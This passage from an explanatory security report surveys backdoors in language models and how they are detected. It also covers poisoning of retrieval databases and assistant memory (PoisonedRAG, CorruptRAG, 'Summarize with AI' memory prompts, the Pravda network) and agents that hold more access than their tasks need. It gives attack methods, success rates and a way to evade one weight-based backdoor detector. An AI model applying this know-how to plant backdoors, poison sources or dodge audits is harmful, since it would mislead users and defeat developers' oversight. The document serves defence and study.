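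Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it, but their experiments don't quite establish this. In the successful attacks, poisoned preference training directly followed poisoned fine-tuning, so it may have preserved a working backdoor instead of reviving a dormant one. When they added clean DPO between the two stages, the later poisoned PPO stage did not restore the backdoor. Developers should therefore check the data at every stage, but one clean stage may have a more lasting effect than "deactivated" implies.

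The results of the pretraining and fine-tuning poisoning experiments are more compatible than they seem. Sanderson and colleagues tested only backdoors for harmful answers, and these also failed to survive in the pretraining experiment. Safety training directly opposes such answers but contains little that would discourage gibberish after a rare string. The amount of poison also differed greatly, with 100 million tokens (0.1 per cent of the data) in pretraining and at most 180 examples in fine-tuning. The pretrained models may also have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly, since their answers to triggered requests often became repetitive. Nobody has separated these explanations by planting the same behaviour at both stages and applying the same later training.

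Safety training does not always remove backdoors for harmful behaviour either. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and the backdoors survived safety training. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested defences from before, during and after fine-tuning and found that they rarely worked against attacks from other phases. The results varied with the model's design and its existing safety training. Even entirely harmless fine-tuning examples could weaken a model's safety training.

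Specialised methods can improve on ordinary post-training. One is targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well despite disturbances to its internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites it as having improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. If an auditor can recover the trigger, the developer can train against it directly. One TrojAI team did this with text models and reduced the attack success rate from 98.7 to 5.8 per cent. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

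### Auditing the finished model

Some audits search for a trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) prompts a model to reproduce fragments of its training data and extracts suspicious strings from them. It then tests whether each string acts like a trigger, by dominating the model's attention (the mechanism that weighs different parts of the input) and making the output unusually predictable. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms.

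The scanner also works better when part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor, as Microsoft found in most of its test models. Souly and colleagues found this much less in their fine-tuned models, so an auditor can't rely on partial triggers working. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor.

Later tests confirm that such scanners depend on the form of the trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a published trigger scanner flagged none of 18 models whose poisoning affected a whole task and had no explicit trigger. The scanner extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18, but it was looking for a trigger. A trigger can also be a topic instead of a string. For a backdoor connected with Harry Potter, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that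 only 1 of 512 unprompted outputs was related to it. An auditor would learn very little from memorised text in that case.

Khilar tried to find triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model and several clean fine-tuned versions, then picks out the token whose effect has changed most abnormally. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. An attacker who knew the test could defeat it by altering the training objective, without making the attack less successful. Someone who only plants text in a dataset cannot alter that objective, so this weakness matters most when the attacker also trains or distributes the model.

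The test also requires a trustworthy original for comparison. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers, assumes that an auditor has no clean version of the model, which is more realistic for a developer whose own pretraining data may be poisoned. A trigger that can be detected in certain weights also may not depend on them. When Khilar reset every weight that the test had examined, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

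TrojAI provides the broadest set of detection results. Its evaluators gave research teams a mix of clean and backdoored models and scored the teams' detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Methods that examined a model's weights were quick but worked less well on large models. Methods that reconstructed the trigger, or the attacker's intended output, generally did better.

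BAIT, the most successful backdoor detector for language models, searches for the planted response. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty, as it would after learning a fixed sentence. BAIT scored 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round and averaged 0.98 in a wider test of 125 models, including three closed OpenAI models. The planted responses in these tests had fixed wording, which suits this method. The scores are little evidence that BAIT can detect a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, where the wording changes every time.

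Backdoors that work less reliably can also be harder to detect. In the official round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators then tested the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 more models, whose triggers fell short of that mark. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, was roughly as poor as random guessing. An attacker who can reach many users may be content with a trigger that works only occasionally. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, the median score fell by less than 0.05.

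False alarms were another persistent problem because clean models sometimes learn accidental shortcuts that resemble planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural" trojans. The programme also covered no models above 7 billion parameters, so its best scores don't show that anyone can reliably audit the much larger models behind current assistants.

An auditor can also question the model. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had another model judge whether something seemed wrong. For the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, the judge raised a concern in every evaluation, but also in 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. Petri, an automated tool that holds longer conversations with a suspect model, hardly distinguished the poisoned model from the clean one.

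The team then made a version that favoured Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan. Half of its training data was clean, and direct questioning worked much less well on it. This matters for a company that rents its assistant, because Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's test require weights that the company can't access. The company can question the assistant, but it would have to mention the right topic to see the planted behaviour.

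## How do false documents and false memories mislead an assistant?

A false statement in a document the assistant fetches or a note it has stored can end up in its answer, even when nobody has tampered with the model.

### How the search chooses passages

Before anyone asks a question, a program called an embedding model turns every stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust*, used one that produces 384 numbers per passage. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and compares it with each passage, usually by cosine similarity:

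sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. Dividing by their lengths means only their directions count. A score of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they have nothing in common. The software ranks the passages by score and passes the top k to the language model.

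Suppose the employee from the earlier example asks what the company pays its supplier, and k is 3. To keep the arithmetic short, each vector has only two numbers, and the question's vector is (0.80, 0.60).

| Passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Forged price list: £60,000 | (0.88, 0.47) | 0.99 |
| Contract: £40,000 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.96 |
| Last year's invoice: £40,000 | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
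| Supplier's email, no price | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.80 |
| Staff rota | (−0.60, 0.80) | 0.00 |

Without the forgery, the model receives the contract, the invoice and the email. The forgery ranks first and pushes out the email, so the model has two passages with the right price and one with the wrong price. If the forgery's wording had been less like the question and it had scored only 0.75, it would have ranked fourth and the model would not have received it. The formula measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true.

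### Two conditions for a false document

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived what a false document must do from the way these systems work. In simplified notation, the assistant's answer to a question Q is

A = M(Q, E(Q; D))

where D is the database, E(Q; D) is the set of top k passages and M is the language model. The attacker adds a set of false texts, Γ, so that the database becomes D ∪ Γ, and wants the answer to be some false statement R.

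The database affects the answer only through E. If none of the false texts reaches the top k, then E(Q; D ∪ Γ) is the same as E(Q; D) and the answer doesn't change. The search must therefore retrieve at least one false text, which is the retrieval condition. The model must then answer R when it receives that text along with whatever else the search found, which is the generation condition. If the model would not have answered R anyway, the chance of success is

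P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(R | retrieved)

Zou and colleagues used a stricter version of the generation condition, in which the model must answer R when the false text is the only passage it receives. This is convenient for an attacker who can't know what else the search will find. It isn't necessary, since a text that fails alone could still lead the model to answer R when combined with other passages.

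Attacks worked best when the false text both resembled the question and made a plausible false statement. Zou and colleagues tested this on questions from Natural Questions, a public dataset. The search always retrieved a text that only repeated the question, but the attack succeeded just 3 per cent of the time. A text optimised only to force an answer out of the model was never among the top results and succeeded 2 per cent of the time. A plausible false statement that was not written to match the question filled about half of the top five places and succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Adding a part that resembled the question raised the false texts' share of those places to 96 per cent and the success rate to 97 per cent.

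The researchers tested this attack on three databases of about 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. For each database, they chose 100 questions and added five false texts per question. The attacker could not read the database, query the model or examine the retriever. Across eight models of that time, including GPT-4, the assistant gave the attacker's chosen answer to between 88 and 99 per cent of the questions.

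Five false texts among millions can mislead the model because the size of the collection affects only the search. These systems retrieved five passages per question, so the false texts usually made up nearly all the passages the model received. When the researchers raised the number of retrieved passages (k) above five, the model also received true passages, and the attack's success rate fell.

### Must false texts outnumber true ones?

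Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that this attack works only when the false passages outnumber those with the correct answer. Planting that many takes a lot of work and makes detection more likely. They also found that, for most of the 50 ordinary questions they checked, fewer than three of the top five results were relevant, so five false passages would outnumber the relevant ones.

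They then limited every attack to one false text per question. Their own method, CorruptRAG, uses a text that presents the correct answer as out of date and the false one as current. *ToxicRAG*, by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), turns this idea into a story where invented events overturn the correct answer and several invented authorities endorse the false one.

| Attack | False texts per question | Models tested | Success rate |
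|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, original test | 5 | Eight, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2 | 88–99% |
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one text | 1 | Four OpenAI models | 52–83% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | Four OpenAI models | 84–98% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | Four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% |

The second row weakens the objection, since even the older attack succeeded more than half the time with a single false text among the five retrieved passages. More false texts help the attacker, but they don't need to be the majority. One reason may be that several of the other passages often don't contain the answer, so a single false text may compete with only one or two that do. CorruptRAG's success rate also stayed about the same when Zhang, Chen and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30.

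The ToxicRAG figures come from searching small samples of databases, which is easier than searching the full databases. Lu and colleagues took questions from databases of millions of texts, but the samples they searched held only 115 to 9,139 clean passages. By default, the language model that wrote the false documents also judged whether the attacks had worked.

Their results also show how much the success rate depends on the set-up. ToxicRAG equalled or beat every rival attack they tried, including CorruptRAG, yet it reached only 61 to 63 per cent on questions from MS-MARCO, which are based on web searches. CorruptRAG therefore did no better than 63 per cent there, although its developers had reported at least 85 per cent on the same dataset with other models and another retriever. A company can't infer its own risk from any of these percentages, but they do show that a single document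 can be enough to mislead an assistant.

### What the model does with altered passages

Fasolino tested the generation condition alone by altering passages after the search had chosen them, using simple rules to swap a name, change a number or insert a negation. The system retrieved three passages per question. It used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a small computer.

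| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing the planted change | Answers that declined to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The "correct answers lost" column covers only runs in which the model had answered correctly from the clean passages. The other two columns cover all runs. In the row for zero passages, Fasolino's program found nothing to edit, so the model received clean text under otherwise identical conditions. Almost no correct answers were lost there, so random variation can't explain the rest of the table.

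Many of the lost answers were refusals. With all three passages altered, the planted change appeared in 15.2 per cent of the answers, so the 72 per cent is not the rate at which the assistant repeats false information. For an employee who needs a price, a refusal is a nuisance, but a wrong figure can cost money. But a refusal does not mean that the model detected the falsehood. Of the answers that contained a planted change, 57.6 per cent quoted the false value and then called the evidence insufficient.

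Fasolino's prompt told the model to answer only from the supplied passages. In a further test without passages, where the model was free to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 77.6 per cent with the clean passages. In another test, under the original instruction, it received three true but irrelevant passages and declined to answer in all 147 runs. Fasolino concludes that, under this instruction, retrieved text replaces the model's knowledge instead of competing with it.

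The instruction is meant to stop a model from answering from outdated or faulty memory. Dropping it might help with famous facts, which these questions covered. It would do little for the office assistant, because general knowledge doesn't include what one company pays one supplier.

The study is small, with one model and 37 distinct questions, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5 to 92.0. Fasolino also could not fully control how many passages changed. When the program tried to change a number in all three, it succeeded only 6 per cent of the time, because most passages contained no suitable number. The rows of the table therefore cover somewhat different questions, which could explain part of the increase.

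When false texts filled nearly the whole context, Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack produced the intended answer about nine times in ten, while Fasolino's planted changes appeared in fewer than one answer in six. The studies used different models and questions, but how the false texts were written probably matters too. Mechanical edits can leave contradictions within a passage, whereas GPT-4 wrote the PoisonedRAG texts to support one particular answer.

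### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant false documents on the web for assistants to retrieve involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites as of early 2025. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a research group, found the sites so awkward for human readers that it suspected they were meant for automated systems, a practice it named "LLM grooming". According to the group's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year.

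Researchers disagree about how well this works. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. Working from Manchester and Bern, they gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) quotes the study as finding that 5 per cent of the responses repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

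Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are questions on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. In the worked example, both conditions would be easy to meet if the contract and the invoice were missing from the shared folder, because even a poorly worded forgery would reach the top three and no document retrieved with it would give the right price.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, later tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are topics with little mainstream coverage. Out of 128 answers each, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 per cent and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. Because the researchers chose these topics deliberately, the results are closer to a worst case than to a typical rate. The choice of questions probably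 explains much of the spread between 5 and 71 per cent.

The largest study also points to retrieval. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), written for a NATO research centre, collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. However, they counted citations, and an assistant can cite a site to correct it.

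The two explanations are partly compatible, because a propagandist can look for data voids and fill them. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that the network has changed the models themselves through their training data. The American Sunlight Project also estimates that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. It calculated this number by multiplying survey results and search trends, so the figure is a rough guess at exposure and does not measure whether anyone believed the answers.

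### How a false memory outlasts the conversation

A false memory goes through one more step than a false document, because the assistant must first decide to store it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the steps separately:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

They hid text in realistic documents, such as news articles and legal filings, to try to make an assistant store an invented fact about its user. They then removed the document and started a new conversation, so that only the assistant's memory could carry the attack over, and checked whether the invented fact affected the new conversation. The table gives their results for false preferences and beliefs when the later questions were on a related topic.

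| Model | Memory written | Retrieved later | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

The OpenAI models stored nearly everything but used it least, while Claude stored the least. A high rate at one step therefore does not necessarily mean the final risk is high. For GPT-5.4, the three rates multiply to about 39 per cent. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined the steps, with a separate program managing the memory, the attacks succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For memories meant to change what an agent does, the range was 3.0 to 66.0 per cent.

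The false preferences and beliefs affected answers to unrelated questions in at most 1 per cent of cases, so a false memory is hard to discover. The office assistant could work normally for weeks with a false bank account number in its notes, until someone asks it to prepare a payment.

The software around a model also affects how many false memories it stores. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of three assistants, and 24 worked on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so these results show that the method works on real products, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

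*MemoryDojo* followed single poisoned items through longer sequences of tasks in five memory systems. Four stored the poison in at least 97 per cent of runs, yet it influenced only 8 to 21 per cent of later tasks. In one banking example, Graphiti, which organises memories as a network of facts, stored the full text, but its search returned only short facts that left the poison out. Tuning the attack to each system raised the share of affected tasks to between 9 and 46 per cent.

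Poisoned memories mislead an assistant less often when ordinary use has also filled its memory with harmless conversations. In a test with tasks from several fields, the researchers first added about 50 such conversations, and the share of affected tasks fell in every system, to between 0 and 5.3 per cent. Low rates per task can still add up over a sequence of tasks. In Memora, the system with the highest rate, 45 per cent of the task sequences contained at least one successful attack.

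A poisoned memory can also multiply when an assistant acts on a false note and saves a record of what it did, because that record becomes a second poisoned note. A later search may find both, which makes the false instruction look like established practice. *MemoryDojo* found such copies in all five systems.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found Hermes much more vulnerable than OpenClaw. Hermes loads its stored memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent requests a search. Hermes's looser rules about what to store also contributed to the difference.

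### Attempts in the wild

Companies have already tried memory poisoning as a form of advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional memories. They came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries, such as health, finance and law. Most of the prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already typed in to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source.

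This route bypasses the training that gives outside text less authority, because the hidden instruction arrives as the user's own request. The user clicked the button without knowing everything the request contained.

The figure of 50 counts attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the memory or how many recommendations changed as a result. It notes that how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour in Copilot that others had reported. It presents its story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier as hypothetical. Sixty days of email traffic also can't show how many such buttons exist on the web. The finding does show that real businesses consider the technique worth trying and that ready-made tools have made it easy.

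### Defences for retrieval and memory

The most direct defence is to control what gets into the database, and researchers have neglected it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 studies in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 describe attacks that begin by corrupting stored content. Of the 56 that mainly present defences, only 4 describe defences that act at that stage. These four either record where each passage came from or trace a bad answer back to the passage that caused it. Controlling what enters the office assistant's database would mean limiting who can edit the folders it searches and recording each change. For the open web, GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. Such a list can block known propaganda sites, but not a new site or a false claim on a reputable one.

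Filters that examine each passage have the same weakness as filters for training data, because a well-written falsehood looks normal. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a language model to screen retrieved texts, it caught 95 per cent of those that contained an outright command but only 10 per cent of the CorruptRAG texts. In the CorruptRAG test, it also wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the clean texts.

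Adding more true passages worked better against some attacks. When PoisonedRAG was limited to one text, the added passages cut its success rate from 69 to 14 per cent, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. CorruptRAG's text calls the correct answer outdated, which gives the assistant a reason to dismiss the true passages that support it.

RobustRAG, one of the defences in the survey, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. In the worked example, the contract and the invoice would each give £40,000 and the forged list £60,000, so the true price would win by two to one. The forgery could not influence how the model reads the other two documents. If the attacker plants no more than a set number of passages, the method can guarantee a correct answer for some questions. Xu and colleagues give the guaranteed share as 69 to 71 per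 cent on a multiple-choice test and 31 to 38 per cent on a harder version. The guarantee requires true evidence to outweigh false evidence, so it offers little protection in a data void.

The easiest way to protect an assistant's memory is to tell the model not to store anything because an outside document tells it to. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated method to refine such a warning. With it, all six models stored 6.2 per cent or less of the false preferences and beliefs, and they still saved memories when the user asked. When the researchers let the attacker adapt to the warning, the rate stayed at zero for Claude and Gemini but rose from 6.2 to 64.6 per cent for Kimi. A company that relies on a warning would have to test it on its own model and retest it after each update.

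Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete anything they don't recognise and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link, but admits that many wouldn't know how to check. Searching for the attacker's words may not help because, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, the assistant can summarise or rewrite the text before storing it. Deleting one bad entry can also leave later copies in place. To remove them all, the memory system would have to record which document each entry came from and copy that record to any new entry based on it.

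## When does an assistant have more access than its task needs?

An assistant has more access than its task needs when it can read, change or send something the task does not require. This happens easily because people usually grant access once to cover many tasks, and each task uses only a small part of it.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) applies it to every program and every user, and distinguishes permission to read something from permission to write to it. A program that only needs to read a price list should therefore be unable to change it.

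Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, apply the principle to AI agents. They count every permission that the agent can make use of, including those it can reach only through a credential that one of its tools holds. The excess for a task t is then

excess(t) = H \ N(t)

where H is the set of permissions the assistant holds, N(t) is the set the task needs, and the backslash means "without".

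Suppose the office assistant can read and send mail from the employee's mailbox and read, edit and delete files in the shared folder. The employee asks what the company pays a supplier and wants a draft reply to the supplier's email. The assistant needs to read that email, the contract and the last invoice, and to save a draft. It doesn't need permission to send mail, delete files, or read any other message or document.

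An administrator can work out H by tracing the assistant's credentials, although this may take a while. N(t) is harder to work out because it often becomes clear only during the task. When the employee asks the question, nobody may know that the contract refers to a price schedule in another folder and that the answer depends on it. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, contrast this with conventional software, whose code engineers can read before it runs. An agent chooses its tool calls as it works, and its usefulness depends on this.

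To complete every supported task without interruption, an assistant must hold all the permissions those tasks need. A permission that is essential for one task is then excess during most of the others. Some excess permissions, such as a delete permission that no task ever uses, can be removed without affecting any task. The rest are there because one assistant does many jobs.

A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studied the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish the permissions that authorise each operation. Google's tables cover 517 APIs, and when any one of several permissions would authorise an operation, Google leaves the choice to the developer. The paper describes two permissions that are each sufficient and minimal, although neither covers everything the other does. Microsoft's rating of privilege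 levels gives both the same value, so the rating doesn't show which is smaller. As a hypothetical example, one permission might open a calendar and a contact list, and another the same calendar and a to-do list. For a task that needs only the calendar, the better choice depends on whether the contacts or the to-do list are more sensitive.

Even when it is clear what access a task needs, the available permissions may be broader. Many assistants connect to other services through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an OAuth permission covers a type of operation, such as sending mail, while a user's request implies a particular one, such as sending a specific draft to a specific supplier.

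Ordinary apps have the same problem. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's marketplace for office software and found that 50 (81 per cent) requested more data access than their functions required. Google Drive apps often asked for extensive write access when they only needed to change certain folders or file types. The researchers judged each app's needs from its description, so some of the access they counted as excessive may have served functions that the description left out.

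### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

Excessive permission is one part of what OWASP calls excessive agency. This risk is on the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a ranking of security risks that OWASP published in August 2026 and that draws on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the entry covers systems that receive more functionality, permissions or autonomy than they need.

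The risk has risen from sixth place in the 2025 edition to third. In the September announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, says the experts' ranking and the incident data agree most clearly on this risk. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and supports the project, so Bargury has an interest in the result.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry in the previous edition, illustrates the division with an assistant that summarises incoming email. The assistant has excess functionality if the plug-in that reads messages also has a function for sending them. It has excess permissions if its login to the mail service allows more than reading. It has excess autonomy if it can send messages without the user reviewing them.

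An operation normally requires both a tool that can perform it and an account with permission for it. If a plug-in has a delete function but logs in with a read-only account, the deletion fails. OWASP also describes the reverse, a tool meant only for reading that connects to a database with an account that can change and delete records. The assistant normally can't delete anything through that tool, but a flaw in the tool could make it possible. If a tool runs any command the model writes, only the account's permissions limit what the assistant can do.

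For this reason, a list of an assistant's tools is a poor guide to its access. The list may also be out of date, because developers sometimes try a plug-in, replace it with a better one and leave the first connected.

Requiring approval in a human-assisted system limits the assistant's autonomy but doesn't remove any of its permissions. A person must approve certain operations, usually those that change or send something. Copilot Cowork, for example, waits for approval before sending an email. But an assistant normally searches the user's files before the user has anything to approve, so approval does little to address excess permission to read.

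### Borrowed access and separate accounts

An assistant can access a company's systems with the user's permissions or through its own account. How it gets more access than its task needs depends on which it uses.

An assistant that uses its user's permissions can't access more than the user can, but users often have very wide access, and they can connect the assistant to more systems themselves. Errico and colleagues describe a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two project trackers, email and a customer-support system. Each connection is useful for some part of the job, but no engineer reviews the combination, and the agent has access to all five systems during every task.

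Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *My Credentials, Please* that an MCP server installed on the user's own computer typically runs with all the user's file permissions, whatever its tools are for. Approving a tool call lets the call go ahead but does not restrict what the program carrying it out can access. Someone who approves a change to one project folder may be relying on a program that can open every file they own.

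An assistant with its own account can have more access than its user. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that serves developers across a company and has credentials for the company's source code and internal services. A developer who cannot open a certain repository can ask the assistant for its contents, and the assistant will fetch them. This requires no software flaw. OWASP describes a similar case in which a tool meant to read one user's documents logs in with a privileged account that can open everyone's.

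This kind of excess grows with the number of people the assistant serves. If 200 employees share an assistant, its account needs whatever access any of them might legitimately use. Unless something checks who is asking, each employee can use the access of the other 199.

Giving an assistant a separate account can also narrow its access. An assistant that only answers questions about holiday entitlement could have an account that opens a single folder, whereas borrowing the user's access might include their whole mailbox. Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that recommends a dedicated identity with a specific scope for each agent, but they consider this hard to achieve for general-purpose agents, whose tasks vary too much for one narrow scope.

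Whether an assistant borrows an employee's access or has its own account also affects accountability. Saltzer and Schroeder use "principal" for whoever receives authorisations in a computer system, and treat the principal as the unit of accountability. If an assistant sends a message using an employee's access, the mail server's records may show only that the employee sent it. If the assistant has its own account, the records identify the assistant but may not show who gave it the task.

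### The GitHub token

Parkinson and colleagues give an example from GitHub, a website where developers store code in repositories and discuss problems as "issues". A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub's MCP server and asks the assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository. This task requires two read-only tools.

The user might authenticate with a classic personal access token, which carries broad rights over repositories. This token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. The table applies the token to a hypothetical user from Parkinson and colleagues who has 50 repositories, 48 of them private.

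| | Needed for the summary | Available with the token |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2 | About 40 |
| Tools that can write | 0 | 16 |
| Repositories | 1 | 50 |
| Combinations of tool and repository | 2 | Up to 2,000 |

The last row multiplies tools by repositories, which gives an upper limit because some tools may not apply to every repository. By this count, the task needs about one combination in a thousand. Counting only the tools would suggest one in twenty, which greatly understates the excess because most of it comes from the 49 repositories unrelated to the request.

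GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one that allowed only reading in that repository would remove nearly all the excess access. Parkinson and colleagues point out that this token would fail at the next task. If the user then asks the assistant to fix a failing build, the assistant needs to write code, and the task after that may involve another repository. A user who doesn't want to create a new token each time has a good reason to choose the broad one. Attackers can also use the excess access, and Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack on private repositories that a read-only token would have prevented.

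### Oversharing in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An assistant that uses a person's access can also reach anything that person was given access to by mistake. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that, by Microsoft's account, Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to see, but many employees can see far more than anyone intended. Some sites are open to the whole company, some files have public links, and some groups have access that nobody has reviewed in years. Microsoft calls this oversharing, lists it among the most common risks of introducing Copilot, and publishes a guide to fixing it.

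John discusses a comic video in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "don't share" and advises her to plan around losing her job in February. The story is invented, but retrieval makes it plausible. A search by meaning can connect a question about next quarter's goals with a plan for the same quarter, even if the employee has never heard of the plan. Without the assistant, she would have had to suspect the file existed and look for it.

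Critics argue that many old sharing settings were tolerable only because files were hard to find. Bargury told John in an interview that companies built their permission systems for people and assumed that the effort required would deter the curious, whereas agents do not get tired or frustrated. Suppose a company of 5,000 people accidentally shares a salary file with all its staff, but only five would ever find it by browsing. The setting is wrong from the start but has little effect. Once each employee's assistant answers ordinary questions by searching every file the employee can open, many more people may see the salaries, even though nobody has changed a permission.

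Microsoft and its critics largely agree that Copilot is meant to follow existing permissions and that those permissions are often too broad. They disagree about how much protection this rule gives. It is a safeguard because it prevents Copilot from giving employees new permissions, but it does not stop exposure from increasing. There is little evidence of how often harm results. Bargury says that Zenity has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it, but gives no number.

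ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports that in early 2026 Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential from users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Companies had set policies to keep Copilot away from such emails, but a code error stopped the policies from working in those two folders. Microsoft tracked the problem from 21 January and later deployed a fix. It said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, but admitted that Copilot should have excluded this content.

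The users were entitled to read these emails because they had written them, but the companies had decided that the assistant should have less access than its user. A company might want this because a summary can carry confidential text into a new document that lacks the label. Copilot failed to apply a correct rule here, unlike in a case of oversharing, where it correctly applies permissions that are wrong.

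Checking only whether the user is authorised would never reveal this fault, because the user was authorised to read every one of the emails. Microsoft said that its access controls remained intact throughout. This suggests that those controls had never kept Copilot out of the emails, and that the exclusion depended on a separate rule that a single coding error could disable.

### Audits of MCP servers

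To measure excess access directly, an audit would have to compare the permissions an assistant holds with those its tasks require. Audits of MCP servers use less direct measures, usually what a tool can reach or whether its behavior matches its description.

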